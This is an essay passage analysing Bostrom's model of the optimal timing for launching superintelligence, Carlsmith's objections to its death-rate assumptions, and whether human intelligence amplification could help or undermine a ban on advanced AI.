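Bostrom's 2026 paper works out the best time to launch a superintelligence if only people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. With a safe superintelligence, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

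(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 96% chance of dying next week in exchange for a small chance of living 1,400 years. Waiting might improve the odds, so Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

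| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

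Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a middling pace. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, people die waiting for little benefit. In this model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and λ is the speed at which the risk declines. A fall of 10% a year makes λ about 0.105 and the threshold about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches this level in eight months.

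Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's death rate before superintelligence is too high. A constant risk of death and an average of 40 years left to live imply that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. At the actual rate, the threshold in the same example falls to about 6%, and the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait would be a little shorter, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, Bostrom's finding that delays should usually be short depends partly on a death rate that is too high for the first decade or two, the period he mainly discusses.

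Some results also depend heavily on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is not to wait. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and rises to about four years if people also have a moderate dislike of gambling with their lives. The results vary less when research reduces the risk by 10% a year or more.

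Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers had a system capable of AGI, because they could study the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by nearly half in the first sixteen months after that point and much more slowly later. If the risk started at 50%, the best pause would be about sixteen months. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before using it widely. This plan would require governments to be able to stop every developer at the last moment, and rapid progress might leave them with more chips and powerful models to control. Carlsmith's brakes would therefore help Bostrom's plan too, although a ban that began today would conflict with it.

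Even among people now alive, interests differ. Someone old or seriously ill may die during a long delay, so on this reasoning they should prefer an earlier launch. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, and each has less to gain personally from a twenty-year ban than a younger leader would. This could reverse if permitted forms of AI helped doctors to slow ageing, because people could then live through a much longer wait for a safer superintelligence.

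The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote its numbers in favour of speed and forget the moral and practical problems it leaves out. That seems likely, though Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

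The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom left for later work. In 2003, he showed that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made its survival more likely. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also considers humanity as a whole, but finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. The two results are compatible, and neither supports keeping a ban until the risk reaches zero, because once the risk is low and falling slowly, waiting longer reduces it only slightly while exposing humanity to other dangers.

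### Cleverer people as the purpose of a ban, and a threat to it

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the delay to make people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, they say that the alignment problem does not look unsolvable, but that people are not intelligent enough to be relied on when they think they have solved it. Carlsmith reports that they want researchers cleverer than today's geniuses. This is a demanding aim, since several generations of embryo selection in a laboratory might produce only a few people cleverer than anyone so far.

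*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) gives a short argument for human intelligence amplification (HIA). It argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so making people more intelligent should help. The first premise is doubtful, because less intelligent people would also have taken longer to invent advanced AI. Whether HIA helps depends on whether it speeds up safety research more than the development of advanced AI.

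Timing is a bigger problem. If laboratories needed ten years to perfect the technique and the children needed twenty to grow up, enhanced researchers would start work about thirty years after the ban began. If the coalition kept methods from improving more than 1.2 times a year, it might delay a group with 16 hidden chips by 47 years, which would give the researchers 17 years to work. It would delay a group with 160 chips by 34 years, which would give them four. If methods improved threefold each year, even the group with 16 chips would reach superintelligence before the first enhanced children were old enough for school.

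*New cause area human intelligence amplification* argues that bringing human intelligence amplification forward by ten years would noticeably reduce the danger over the next 40 or 50 years. A commenter replied that this helps little if AGI arrives within fifteen years. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* answers that nobody should be so confident of an early date, because AI systems still need far more examples than people do and are worse at producing good new concepts. This is a fair reason for doubt, but AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, so that doubt is a poor basis for a plan that can't begin to work for thirty years.

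Enhanced people could also break the ban. They might find methods that need fewer chips, and a covert project with ten of them might do what now takes a large company. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that restricting enhancement to selected people would be largely unworkable and morally fraught, especially as parents can already buy embryo screening. A coalition therefore could not ensure that only trustworthy safety researchers had enhanced intelligence. Carlsmith adds that enhanced people might seek power or hold values that others do not share, as people fear AI might.

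Suppose enhanced researchers start work in year 30 and, despite the ban, their discoveries raise the rate of improvement from a factor of 1.2 a year to a factor of 2. If those discoveries reached the group with 16 chips, it would be ready in about year 34 instead of year 47. Enhanced safety researchers would then have four years instead of 17, though they might use those years better than ordinary researchers would. Enhanced people could also work as inspectors, which might recover some of the lost time.

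Brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is probably decades away too. A coalition that funded it to make AI safe would also be opening another route to superintelligence.

Children take twenty years to grow up, which limits both the benefit and the danger of genetic enhancement. During a ten-year delay, enhanced children would be too young to solve the alignment problem or help a covert AI project, so their effect on AI would give a coalition little reason to fund or forbid enhancement. A coalition that expected to hold out for fifty years would have to decide long before the effects appeared, because the people who might save or break the ban in its fourth decade would be born about twenty years earlier.
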